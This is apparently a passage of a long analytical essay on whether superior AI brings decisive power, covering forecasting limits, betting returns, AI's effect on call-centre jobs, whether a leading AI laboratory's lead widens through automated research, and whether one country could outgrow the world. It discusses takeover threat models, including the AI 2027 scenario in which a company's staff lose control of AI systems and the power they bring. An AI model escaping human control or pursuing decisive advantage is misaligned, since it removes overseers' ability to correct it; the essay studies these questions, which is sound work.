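For events that are 70 percent likely, a forecaster who is off by 20 percentage points scores 0.25 on average, one who is off by 10 scores 0.22, one who is off by 5 scores 0.2125, and a perfect forecaster scores 0.21. Halving the error from 20 points to 10 improves the score by 12 percent, halving it again improves it by only about 3 percent, and removing the remaining error improves it by just over 1 percent. This shrinking gain, called saturation, applies equally to people and machines.

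The tie at Metaculus doesn't prove that both teams are near this limit, because two teams can be equally far from it. On a separate benchmark called ForecastBench, GPT-4.5 had a Brier score of 0.101 in October 2025, against 0.081 for *superforecasters*, people with an outstanding forecasting record, according to *AI forecasting in 2026*. By July 2026, AI models and superforecasters were probably tied there too (Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*).

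ForecastBench shows its forecasters the current market price for some events. *The copier line* found that 442 of 527 forecasters would have done better by copying that price, and that none demonstrably beat it. This fits the idea that public information limits how accurate forecasts can be, although many of the 527 were probably weak forecasters.

The limit on forecasting accuracy can also change with the information available. A close election may be unpredictable to everyone who reads the same polls, but less so to someone with better data. An AI that finds information others have missed could therefore beat what now looks like the best possible score.

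### How a bettor can multiply a small edge

Suppose a market offers even odds on events that are really 55 percent likely. A bettor who knows this stakes 10 percent of her money each time, so a win multiplies her money by 1.1 and a loss multiplies it by 0.9. In 1,000 bets she typically wins 550 and loses 450, which leaves her with

1.1^550 × 0.9^450 ≈ 150

times what she started with. To get the growth per bet, we can average the logarithms:

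0.55 × ln(1.1) + 0.45 × ln(0.9) ≈ 0.005

Her money grows by about 0.5 percent per bet. A forecaster who gives these events a 55 percent chance gets a Brier score only 1 percent better than one who gives them 50 percent.

The 150-fold gain is the median, and luck still matters a lot. She has about a 6 percent chance of losing money over the 1,000 bets and a two-thirds chance of ending with between 6 and 3,500 times her starting money.

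She also has to choose the right stake. If she wins an even-odds bet with probability p, her money grows fastest when she stakes a fraction 2p − 1 of it, a rule called the *Kelly criterion*. Here that fraction is 10 percent. If she stakes 20 percent, her money doesn't grow. And if she is wrong about her edge and has only a 50 percent chance of winning, staking 10 percent typically leaves her with less than 1 percent of her money after 1,000 bets.

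Metaculus's points translate directly into betting gains. Suppose the professionals could bet against the bots at odds that matched the bots' forecasts, and divided their money between yes and no according to their own probabilities. Each question would multiply their money by p1/p2, the ratio used in the score. A lead of half a point per question would multiply their money about 150-fold over 1,000 questions. The summer lead of 0.26 points is far too small to distinguish from luck over one summer, but if it were real, it would multiply their money about 13-fold over the same number of questions.

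Some people claim to have already made this kind of money. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, by Scott Alexander, reports a founder's claim to have turned $35 into $2 million on the prediction market Kalshi. At 0.5 percent growth per bet, that would take about 2,200 bets. But people whose bots lost money have less reason to talk about it, so a few such stories are weak evidence of skill.

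### Thin markets and moving prices

The bettor's money can't keep growing at this rate, because her own bets move the price. Suppose a contract pays $1 if an event happens. It costs 50 cents but is worth 55, and every $1,000 she spends raises the price by 1 cent. After she spends $5,000, the price is 55 cents, and buying more would lose money on average. Her expected profit is about $240.

She can't expect more than that from this market whether she has $100,000 or $10 million, so the forecasting edge that multiplied her money when she was poor now adds a fixed amount. Another 1,000 such bets would bring in about $240,000, which would more than triple the smaller sum but add only 2.4 percent to the larger one.

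Her gains also shrink if a rival runs the same model and buys first, because the price is already 55 cents when she tries to buy. Sellers who keep losing to her may stop offering such good prices. If bets take three months to settle, she can reinvest her winnings only four times a year, however many markets she bets in at once.

### Why superhuman skill might bring little power

In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, Barak and Edelman (2022) apply the idea of a common limit more broadly, to power in general. They argue that extra skill helps less the further ahead anyone tries to predict, until the best methods do no better than a rule of thumb. Complex weather models, for example, beat simple ones for days or weeks ahead, and then lose their advantage.

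For example, if small errors double every day and make a forecast useless once they have grown a thousandfold, the forecast is good for about 10 days. Measuring today's weather ten times as accurately would extend that to about 13 days. Extending it to 20 days would take measurements a thousand times as accurate as the original ones.

Barak and Edelman therefore expect AI to be much more useful as an engineer than as a chief executive. Engineers can test a bridge design before building it, but a company learns whether a ten-year strategy works only by following it. They also think we should compare a long-term AI planner with people who have AI tools, since people won't compete unaided. In their thought experiment, a firm with AI engineers and a human chief executive competes with a firm that is entirely AI, and they doubt the all-AI firm would have a decisive advantage.

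Barak and Edelman cite Swedish army tests of cognitive ability as evidence. Men who later ran companies with at least 250 employees had scored about 0.85 standard deviations above average. Doctors had scored higher, at about 1.2, yet the executives earned three times as much. If raw cognitive skill were the key to leading a large company, they would expect its leaders to have scored much higher. But the test measures only some of the abilities that executives need, and it covers only the human range. The high pay may even suggest that small differences between executives are worth a lot when each decision affects a whole company.

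In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that AI will far surpass people at most tasks. They argue that machines dominate chess because it rewards rapid calculation, and that few real tasks do. They predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams with simple automated tools, at forecasting events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests. They note that existing tests of persuasion ask people to give up very little, such as a £20 bonus that goes to charity.

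The 2026 critique *AI is not normal technology* argues that these predictions are failing or soon will. The team results don't yet settle whether the forecasting prediction is failing. Bots have caught up with professionals but haven't clearly passed them, and the improvement between spring and summer was not statistically significant. If people are close to the limit, the bots should stay roughly level with them even as the underlying models get much better. A growing lead for the bots would show that the limit was higher than Narayanan and Kapoor thought.

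### Speed, copies and coordination

A planner who can react quickly has less need to predict. If an AI can change its plan every minute while its rivals take a week, it doesn't have to know what they will do next year. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that where a task does need superhuman speed, as in controlling a nuclear reactor, people can automate the fast part and keep control of the rest. That works well for a reactor, where there is no opponent, but it is less reassuring in a contest where the side that waits for human decisions may lose.

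Having many copies of an AI also helps, because luck averages out over many decisions. Suppose two companies compete for 10,000 customers, and the one with better AI has an independent 51 percent chance of winning each. That company has about a 98 percent chance of winning more customers than its rival, but its share would still be only about 51 percent. The edge brings much more power if whoever wins a majority takes everything, as in some elections, or if the company can reinvest its gains, as the bettor did.

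Copies are less useful when they all make the same mistakes. If 100 forecasters each miss by 10 percentage points in random directions, their average misses by about 1 point, but if they all miss in the same direction, the average still misses by 10. Adding weaker forecasters can also make a team worse. The ten best bots in the summer contest nearly tied the professionals, but when Wilson combined all 274, they trailed by 12 points.

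Copies of an AI system may coordinate more easily than people, because they share the same training and may pursue the same goals. Large human organisations spend much of their time reaching agreement and checking that members keep to it. If a few companies each run a million copies of one system, a handful of models could make decisions that millions of people now make separately.

The AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI rapidly surpasses people, replied to Narayanan and Kapoor in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. It sees no reason why any limit on AI should lie near the human level. Self-driving cars took decades to develop, but teenagers learn to drive in a few months, which clearly shows that much faster learning is possible. Faster learning won't make a coin toss predictable, but it could give AI a large advantage wherever people are still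 far from the limit.

They also argue that the most eager users determine how fast AI spreads. Hospitals have been slow to adopt official AI prediction tools, yet one study found that 76 percent of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. In their scenario, the most important users are AI companies, governments and armed forces. They expect AI companies to use AI to build better AI, then use that AI to overcome other obstacles, such as slow bureaucracies.

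Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that many limits on AI's power lie outside the AI itself, so an AI can't remove them by improving its own design. A law that requires a human signature is one example. But such limits last only while people keep them in place. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that if a person must approve every AI action, the person tends to approve without really checking, or a less careful competitor wins. At five minutes each, approving 10,000 decisions would take one person about 21 working weeks. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer audits, monitoring and automatic shut-offs, which need less human time.

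In November 2025, the two camps published a joint essay in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. Both expect continuous progress, but the *AI 2027* camp thinks it will accelerate sharply once AI automates AI research.

### One system for every similar job

In paid work, AI needn't be superhuman to displace people. A system that answers customers' calls for 5 percent less than people charge can take every similar job, because its supplier can copy it cheaply, whereas a person offering the same discount can take only one.

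Suppose a person costs $5 per call and an AI costs 10 cents. Each time the AI fails, a person has to take the call after all, and the annoyed customer costs the company another $10 in lost business. If f is the share of calls that the AI fails, its average cost in dollars is

0.10 + 15f

At a failure rate of 34 percent, the AI costs $5.20 per call and the company keeps its staff. Reducing the failure rate to 31 percent lowers the cost to $4.75, and the company can then replace them. This three-percentage-point improvement could therefore shift every job of this kind to AI, but the change is usually more gradual because companies can give the AI the easy calls first.

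*Where will call center workers go* puts the cost of a call at $2 to $10 for a person and pennies for AI. It attributes the slow pace of automation mainly to the technology not being good enough yet. Customers strongly prefer to deal with people, and some companies that dismissed call centre workers soon rehired them.

### Why people might still have work

People could keep their jobs even if AI became better at everything, as long as computing power were scarce. Suppose a computer can write 10 programs or answer 20 calls an hour, and a person can write 1 program or answer 10 calls. Each program is worth $50 and each call $6.

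The computer is better at both tasks, but it earns $500 an hour from programs and $120 from calls. As long as there are few computers, all of them write programs, and renting one to answer calls costs about $500 an hour, or $25 per call. A person can answer calls for $6 each and earn $60 an hour, which is more than the $50 she could earn from programming.

Economists say that people have a *comparative advantage* in answering calls, because a person gives up only a tenth of a program for each call, while a computer gives up half.

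This protection weakens as computers become plentiful. Once they have done the most valuable programming, the next program is worth less and the rent falls. The table leaves out this effect because it keeps the value of a call at $6.

| Hourly rent for a computer | Cost per call by computer | Most a person can earn per hour from calls |
|---|---|---|
| $500 | $25.00 | $60 |
| $120 | $6.00 | $60 |
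| $40 | $2.00 | $20 |
| $10 | $0.50 | $5 |

When renting the computer costs less than $120 an hour, the rent determines a person's wage for answering calls. A person answers as many calls in an hour as the computer does in half an hour, so nobody will pay her more than half the computer's hourly rent.

### What limits wages in the long run

*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) models an economy in which AI can do all useful work with enough computing power, and computing power keeps growing. In this model, wages can't rise above the cost of the computing power needed to do the same work, as in the lower rows of the table.

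Restrepo divides work into two kinds. *Bottleneck* work, such as producing energy or food, has to expand for the economy to keep growing. The economy can grow without more *supplementary* work, which may include crafts, hospitality and customer support. In the model, AI eventually takes part in all bottleneck work, but people alone may still do some supplementary work.

It can make sense to use AI for bottleneck work even where people have the comparative advantage. Suppose the economy needs programs and answered calls in equal proportion, and at first only people answer calls. If the number of calls answered stays fixed while computers write more and more programs, the extra programs soon become useless. It then makes sense to have some computers answer calls. People can go on answering calls, but the cost of computing now sets the price of answering them.

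Wages don't fall to zero in this model, because computing power always has another valuable use. Total wages are at least as high as before AI. Restrepo reasons that a group of workers could always set up a zone without AI and produce what they used to, so employers have to pay them at least that much on average, though some groups can still lose. The argument assumes that only labour and computing power are scarce. If the zone had to compete with data centres for land and energy, workers might not be able to earn their old wages there.

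Even if wages rise, labour's *share* of income approaches zero. Let H be the computing power needed to replace all human work and Q the computing power that the economy has. Labour's share can't exceed

H/(Q + H)

The limit is one half if Q equals H and 1 percent if Q is 99 times H. In the second case, most income goes to whoever owns the computers. Restrepo estimates that the world's brains still perform thousands of times more computation than its computers, so that point would be a long way off. But replacing a job may take far less computation than imitating a whole brain.

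### What has happened in call centres

Call centres are an early test of these ideas because AI can already answer calls cheaply. If AI could do the whole job for 10 cents a call, a person who answers 10 calls an hour could earn at most $1 an hour. Companies still pay people far more than that, so AI can't yet replace them completely. People keep these jobs mainly because they are still better at some of the calls. Comparative advantage doesn't explain this well, since companies aren't short of computing power when a call costs pennies.

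Restrepo's model suggests that this kind of protection can end abruptly. If computing power is scarce, AI takes over the work gradually as more becomes available. But if the obstacle is that nobody knows how to automate the work, there may already be plenty of computing power when someone works out how, and wages can then drop suddenly.

The decline has been gradual so far. Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, published in October 2026, found that the number of call centre workers worldwide was 5.3 percent below its December 2023 peak. Employment had fallen year on year in each of the last eight quarters, after 62 quarters without such a fall, and the latest fall was the steepest.

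The decline began in rich countries at about the time AI chatbots spread, but that doesn't prove the chatbots caused it. A comparison within middle-income countries is more informative. Call centre employment there grew in step with other office work until ChatGPT appeared, then stalled or fell while other office work kept growing, so a general slump can't explain the change. Of the workers who moved to other jobs, only 10.8 percent reached better-paid fields such as technical support or software. Half moved to other service, sales or office jobs, usually for less pay.

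In the Philippines, one of the largest call centre countries, employment is still rising. *AI remains helpful to contact centers* (Ayeng, 2026) reports that the industry's association counted 1.68 million full-time workers in June 2026, up 4 percent, or about 65,000 people. The association has an interest in reporting growth. Its figure also includes other outsourced office work, so it isn't directly comparable with Revelio's.

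Both sets of figures could still be right, because AI may move jobs between countries as well as remove them. Fortune (2026) cites research in which automatic translation of eBay listings raised international exports by 17.5 percent. The economist Emma Harrington told the magazine that AI may also make labour easier to trade across languages. A company could then close a call centre in a rich country and open a smaller one in Manila, which would raise employment in the Philippines but lower it worldwide.

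AI tools can also reduce the number of workers a company needs without completely replacing any of them. Fortune mentions one that raised hourly productivity by an average of 14 percent. With it, about 12 percent fewer workers could handle the same number of calls. The worldwide decline in workers is less than half that, perhaps because the number of calls has grown or because many workers don't have such tools yet.

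Local causes can also hide the effect of AI. Jamaica lost a third of its outsourcing jobs in two years, but the head of its industry association blamed low productivity, a hurricane and a shortage of workers (Jamaica Gleaner, *20,000 outsourcing jobs lost, but AI not to blame, say experts*, 2026).

The Philippine industry may already be changing as Restrepo's model would suggest. Ammachchi (2026) reports in *The Philippine Paradox* that the industry's export revenue is still rising while its job growth slows. If companies continue to need fewer workers for the same amount of business, Philippine employment will keep growing only while enough new work arrives from abroad.

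## An AI laboratory a few months ahead: does the lead widen?

AI research is part of the work that AI can take over. A laboratory whose models speed up its own research might turn a lead of a few months into an enormous one. But if its rivals speed up too, its lead may get shorter.

*Lead time* is how long a follower needs to reach the level the leader has now. If capability doubles every D months and the lead time is L months, the leader is more capable by a factor of

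2^(L/D)

A six-month lead makes the leader twice as capable if capability doubles every six months, and 64 times as capable if it doubles every month. But if the lead also shrinks to one month when capability doubles monthly, the leader is still only twice as capable.

### Kokotajlo's argument

In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019), Daniel Kokotajlo argued that a lead of 0.3 to 3 years could be enough for world domination, even if AI never improved in a sudden jump. He thought the strongest country could, several times in the past 300 years, have defeated the entire world of 30 years earlier. The best fleets of 1850, for example, were obsolete by 1860. Paul Christiano had predicted that the AI era would be like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster. At that pace, 30 years of progress would take 0.3 to 3 years.

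The leader could use everyone's public ideas as well as its own secret ones, so it wouldn't have to invent more than the rest of the world combined. Kokotajlo expected research to speed up much more than leaks and spying would. Even with spies inside the Manhattan Project, the Soviet Union needed another four years to build an atomic bomb. Kokotajlo estimated at least a 30 percent chance that a single project would gain the ability to take over.

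Christiano objected in the comments that secrecy is expensive. Companies sell access to their inventions to fund new ones, so a company that sells nothing falls behind. Kokotajlo replied that DeepMind had lost money for years with its parent company's support. But he came to see that in an economy growing that fast, a rich backer could be relatively poor three years later. Christiano found it easier to imagine a major country pulling ahead.

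Another commenter noted that the 30-year figure came from large countries. A project that spends a billion dollars a year is about 1/100,000 of the world economy, so it would have to double almost 17 times to match the whole. Kokotajlo answered that Hernán Cortés had started with an even smaller fraction of Mexico's resources and ruled it three years later. His example is a good reason not to equate size with power, but we can't infer from it how long a lead an AI company would need.

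### Kokotajlo's correction

In January 2021, Kokotajlo wrote in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* that he had made a big mistake by confusing a lead in ideas with a lead in time.

Suppose public research produces 90 ideas a month, and the leader finds 10 more that it keeps secret. The leader has saved up 540 secret ideas. Its rival has only the public ideas and gains 90 a month, so the leader is six months ahead.

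Research everywhere then becomes ten times faster. The rival now gains 900 ideas a month, so the leader's 540 secret ideas put it only 18 days ahead. After a year the leader has 1,740 secret ideas, over three times as many, but its lead is still less than two months. Getting the lead back to six months would take about four years.

The leader does much better if it makes more of the progress itself. If 30 of every 100 ideas it gains are its own, its lead takes about a year to return to six months. If half are its own, that takes five and a half months, and after a year its lead is twice what it was before the speed-up.

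If neither side shares anything, the lead time doesn't shrink. Kokotajlo compared this to two identical cars that join a motorway three seconds apart. The distance between them grows as they accelerate, but the second car stays three seconds behind. In the same way, a six-month lead could become a 64-fold difference in capability.

After the correction, the leader in the example still has the same lead in ideas, because 18 days of research now produces as much as six months did before. Its lead is as valuable as it was, but the original argument required the speed-up to make the leader more powerful, and it hasn't. When a commenter suggested that power might depend on the lead in ideas instead of time, Kokotajlo said that it might.

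Some ways of sharing ideas may also stay slow as progress speeds up. If a secret method reaches rivals after a year, when someone who knows it changes jobs, the leader will have had it for two doublings of capability at one doubling every six months, or twelve at one every month. Kokotajlo thought this made a decisive advantage more likely than in earlier periods, but he didn't know whether it would outweigh the automatic shrinking of the lead.

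### Who gets the faster tools?

Automated research can widen the lead or fail to widen it. Suppose two laboratories each gain one point a month on a capability index, and the leader is six points ahead. The leader then builds an AI that doubles the speed of research.

| Who uses the faster AI | Gap after a year | Lead time after a year |
|---|---|---|
| Both laboratories from the start | 6 points | 3 months |
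| The follower builds its own on reaching the leader's old level | 12 points | 6 months |
| Only the leader | 18 points | 18 months |

A leader that sells its best model may speed up its rivals' research as well as its own. *My picture of the present in AI* suggests this may already be happening, since most people at Google DeepMind may be using Anthropic's models.

In the scenario *AI 2027*, a fictional company called OpenBrain uses its AI to automate research. It develops AI that codes better than any person, then AI that outperforms people at research, and then superintelligence, each within months of the last. A rival six months behind would still be automating its programming while OpenBrain had AI that no human researcher could match. But OpenBrain gradually becomes a corporation of AIs, and its staff lose control of what they have built and the power it brings.

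Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress at first went at about 65 percent of the pace in the AI 2027 scenario. They raised that figure to 75 percent in July.

Their view changed in November, after METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, published a study of Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's staff spent eleven weeks there. They estimated that since October 2025, Anthropic's scores on a capability index had risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR guessed that AI caused about 80 percent of the acceleration.

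Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated from this that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast, which put the speed-up five months ahead of the scenario. Unless developers deliberately slow down, they now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, meaning AI so good that a company would rather have it and no human researchers than the world's best human researchers and no AI. In August, even the author who expected this soonest had given it only a 50 percent chance of arriving before 2029.

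A 1.7-fold speed-up is large because AI must help with much more than programming to achieve it. *My picture of the present in AI* estimates that making engineering 1.6 times as fast speeds up overall progress only 1.15 to 1.2 times, because progress also depends on other labour, computing power and data. At that elasticity, 0.3 to 0.4, engineering would have to become about four to six times as fast to produce METR's result, unless AI also helped with other work, such as choosing experiments.

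### Did AI cause the acceleration?

The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist offers a simpler explanation for Anthropic's progress in a comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024). OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models. Nobody credited AI assistance for that speedup, because AI agents weren't good enough at the time. Anthropic's models had the same speedup in late 2025, so Anthropic may have been late to adopt the training method behind reasoning models. If so, its speedup would be a one-time change rather than the start of a feedback loop.

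This would also be an example of a lead that didn't last. OpenAI overtook its rivals after its progress sped up, and Anthropic caught up after its own progress did. METR's estimate falls to 1.4 when it includes every developer's models, so progress has sped up less across the industry than at Anthropic. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other developers' models.

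OpenAI's own data show a sharper change. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the *pretraining loss* of its models in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns to predict text, and the loss measures how badly it predicts text it hasn't seen, in this case OpenAI's own code. Cotra and Denain (2026) analysed the data for METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. They found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and has fallen by 0.156 a year since then, about seven times as fast.

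In *gw's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong user called gw thinks that OpenAI was catching up after failing to scale up pretraining for two years, and that it applied two years of human research all at once in a model from around March 2026. The earlier data fit this explanation quite well, since the loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, as Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. He also mentions a concern that the models split text into tokens differently, which could distort the comparison.

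Broader measures of capability don't show the same break in trend. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's tentative explanation that models differ in how well they use additional output. A sevenfold change in loss therefore doesn't mean that OpenAI's models are becoming useful seven times as fast.

Even if AI did cause these accelerations, the leader's lead might not grow. For the lead to grow, the loop also has to keep going. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises METR as having seen no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI.) But rivals may enter the same loop a few months later, as in the second row of the table.

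### Thresholds

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think one laboratory could suddenly pull far ahead of the rest. *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, compares AI to a nuclear chain reaction. If each neutron produces an average of 0.99 new ones, 1,000 neutrons dwindle to about 7 after 500 generations. If each produces 1.01, they grow to about 145,000. AI that builds better AI might have a similar threshold, so two laboratories with almost equal models could be on opposite sides of it.

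They also compare humans with chimpanzees. Human brains are similar in structure to chimpanzee brains and just three or four times larger, but only humans have been to the moon. This is a weaker example for laboratories that are nearly level, because a threefold difference in brain size isn't a small edge.

A capability threshold makes each month of lead time more valuable without lengthening the lead. A follower that crosses it three months after the leader is still three months behind, though by then the leader may be vastly more capable. The risk for the follower is that the leader may be able to use those three months to stop it from crossing. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that nobody knows where the thresholds are, so their argument is a reason to prepare for the gap to widen suddenly, but it doesn't help predict when that will happen.

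### Secret methods and computing power

Secrecy can protect a lead if progress comes mainly from better methods, but if it comes mainly from computing power, a follower needs chips even when it knows the methods. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, gives some support to both possibilities in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He wrote that better algorithms had contributed most to recent growth in capability, but that computing power was still "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

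Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some of the most advanced, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. A cluster of 25,000 chips could do that many in about 116 days if each performed 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. Many organisations could afford this if they knew the recipe, because they wouldn't have to pay for the failed experiments that went into finding it, which probably used far more computing power. A stolen recipe could therefore be very valuable. Lifland and colleagues think China could probably steal the one for a superhuman AI researcher, and perhaps the finished model too.

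Followers with less computing power may gain less from the methods they copy. MIT FutureTech's *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI* found that most efficiency gains in pretraining over the past decade came from methods that help more at larger scales. Such a method might cut a small laboratory's computing needs by half and a large one's by nine tenths. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* argues that these methods could make an explosion of progress from software alone more or less likely, depending on other assumptions.

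Computing power also limits the leader. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) models algorithmic progress as dependent on investment in computing power. In this model, if that investment grows half as fast, so does the length of the tasks that AI can complete. A laboratory with a million AI researchers would still have to wait for chips to run their experiments, and it can't use chips for research while they are serving customers.

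### How followers catch up

The AI Security Institute found that open models lag by four to seven months, so a follower may need only one or two new models to catch up with where the leader is now.

We can also estimate how long a follower with fewer chips needs. If the computing power required for a given capability falls by a factor of c each year, a follower with a tenth of the leader's computing power can match the leader's current model after

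ln(10)/ln(c) years

Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* uses a tenfold figure for America's advantage over China. The table assumes that the follower learns about each improvement immediately and that its computing power doesn't grow.

| Yearly fall in computing power needed | Time to match the leader's current model |
|---|---|
| 3-fold | 25 months |
| 6-fold | 15 months |
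| 16-fold | 10 months |
| 60-fold | 7 months |

The threefold figure comes from a study of pretraining between 2012 and 2023, and the sixfold figure comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025). The two highest estimates are from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that warns about advanced AI. Its *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) covers models from 2023 to 2025 and includes improvements made after pretraining.

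A reader of the LessWrong version of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress* objected that the high figures depended mainly on two models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3. Their developers had used enormous computing power to make up for inefficient methods, so later models could easily match them with much less. Followers might take considerably longer to match an efficient leader.

*Distillation* can help a follower catch up sooner. The follower sends a large number of questions to the leader's model and trains its own model on the answers. This can be much cheaper than working out how to produce such good answers from scratch, and it doesn't require the leader to reveal its methods.

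But followers can distil only from a model they can use. Suppose the leader finishes a model in January and releases it in April. If the follower needs two months to distil it, it catches up with the January model in June, five months late. If the leader waits until July to release the model, the follower is eight months late. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), Anthropic had three unreleased models from August, September and November 2026, and the November model was well ahead of its best public model. Comparisons between public models can therefore make the leader's advantage look smaller than it is.

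Anthropic can't easily stop selling its models, because it has promised to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on computing power, a point close to Christiano's objection. But it can sell access while keeping its methods secret, and it seems to be trying to do so. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

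Staff who move to a rival can still take methods with them. Their most useful contribution is probably practical knowledge that a stolen document leaves out, such as which experiments failed. But people don't change jobs any faster when research speeds up, so these moves then do less to help followers keep up.

Secrecy may also keep followers competing, as hidden progress did in the patent-race models. Pachocki acknowledged that publishing OpenAI's results showed competitors more clearly where the company stood. That could encourage competitors close behind and discourage those further back.

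### How to recognise a widening lead

The best measure of the lead would compare how long rivals take to match the leader's best *internal* model with how fast that model improves. If followers stay seven months behind while the time capability takes to double falls from seven months to three and a half, the leader goes from twice to four times as capable as the followers. The capability gap could therefore widen even if the lag between public models stayed the same.

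Another warning sign would be if the leader kept its best models to itself for longer, or stopped selling them to other AI developers. The leader would be giving up income, presumably because it valued the research advantage more. This would be easier if a government covered its costs.

The next year or so should also help settle the disagreement about Anthropic's acceleration. If the acceleration came from a training method that OpenAI had adopted earlier, Anthropic should continue at roughly its new speed, and another developer could overtake Anthropic with the next good idea. If Anthropic's own AI is driving the acceleration, each new model should speed up the research further, and rivals should fall behind unless they can use equally good AI.

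## A country ahead in AI: can it outgrow the others?

A country whose laboratories lead in AI could use their models throughout its economy, including in factories, hospitals and research. In *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (Forethought, 2025), Tom Davidson asks whether such a country might come to produce nearly all of the world's output without attacking anyone.

In recent history, economies have grown roughly *exponentially*, by about the same percentage every year. If two countries grow by 3 percent a year and one starts 5 percent ahead, it will still be 5 percent ahead a century later. Davidson expects AGI to change this. A country today can't quickly turn extra output into extra workers, but one with capable AI and robots could. More output would pay for more machine labour, which would produce more output, so the growth rate would keep rising. Davidson acknowledges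 that most economists don't expect AGI to speed up growth very much.

### Why the larger economy pulls away

Davidson illustrates the idea with *hyperbolic* growth, in which an economy's growth rate is proportional to its size:

Y(t) = Y0/(1 − kY0t)

Here Y0 is output at the start, Y(t) is output after t years, and k is a constant. An economy of size Y grows at a rate of kY a year, so one that is twice as large grows twice as fast.

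Suppose country A starts with an output of 105, country B starts with 100, and k is 0.0003. A then initially grows at 3.15 percent a year and B at 3 percent.

| Year | A's output | B's output | A's output divided by B's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 105 | 100 | 1.05 |
| 10 | 153 | 143 | 1.07 |
| 20 | 284 | 250 | 1.14 |
| 30 | 1,909 | 1,000 | 1.9 |
| 31 | 4,468 | 1,429 | 3.1 |
| 31.5 | 13,548 | 1,818 | 7.5 |
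| 31.7 | 72,414 | 2,041 | 35 |

For 20 years very little seems to happen, and then A gets far ahead of B. Both countries follow the same curve, with B always 19 months behind, but the gap widens because each country grows more and more in 19 months.

A few weeks after the last row, the formula gives A an infinite output, so real growth would have to slow at some point. How far A gets ahead depends on how fast economies are growing by then. In Davidson's example, the leader starts 50 percent larger, which puts it about 14 years ahead at today's growth rates. If economies eventually double every two years, a 14-year lead amounts to seven doublings, which makes the leader 128 times as large as the follower. A country that starts only 5 percent larger is 19 months ahead, so it would need much faster growth to reach the same ratio, with economies doubling about every 12 weeks. Davidson thinks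 that an economy with the best possible technology might double in weeks.

### Trade, suppliers and allies

The example assumes that each country grows alone. Countries that trade can share in each other's growth, so the size of the whole trading bloc matters more than that of any member. The United States produces about 25 percent of world output. If everyone got AGI at the same time and all the other countries traded with one another, their bloc would produce about 75 percent and would outgrow the United States. Davidson concludes that a country or bloc needs more than half of world output to outgrow the rest.

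He thinks a lead in AI could take the United States past that threshold. Britain's share of world output rose from 1 percent in 1500 to 8 percent in 1900. If American output rose eightfold relative to everyone else's, the American share would go from a quarter to about 73 percent. The same rise would give China two thirds. But Britain took four centuries, started from a tiny share and never came close to producing half of the world's output, so its history is weak evidence that any country could.

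A group of allies might not need such a rise. By Davidson's figures, the United States, the European Union, Japan, the United Kingdom, Canada and Australia together produce about 50.5 percent of world output. Without Australia, they would lose their majority and have 49 percent.

No country can make everything it needs. Advanced chips depend on specialised companies in several countries, such as the Dutch firm ASML, whose machines print the circuits. Davidson considers a leading country that produces more than half of world output and suddenly stops trading. If every country's output falls to a third, the leader still has its majority. If its output then doubled every year, it would regain its old level in just over a year and a half. If it doubled every week, that would take 11 days. The leader could also cut its ties gradually, or threaten to cut them to get a trade deal that keeps it ahead.

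This works only if the break hurts both sides about equally. Suppose the leader produces 60 units and the others 40. If the leader loses four fifths of its output because it can't get chip-making machines, while the others lose only half, the leader falls to 12 units and the others to 20. A country with 60 percent of the world's output could therefore be in a weak position if it depends on others for a few essential goods.

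Davidson also asks whether allies would trust one another. If 51 people out of 100 can outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 can later do the same to the remaining 25, and so on until only two are left. Anyone who foresees this has a reason not to join the original 51. Davidson thinks a shared ideology, such as a commitment to democracy, could hold a bloc together. This is less of a problem for a single country, because its government can stop half the economy from breaking away.

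### Can the others copy fast enough?

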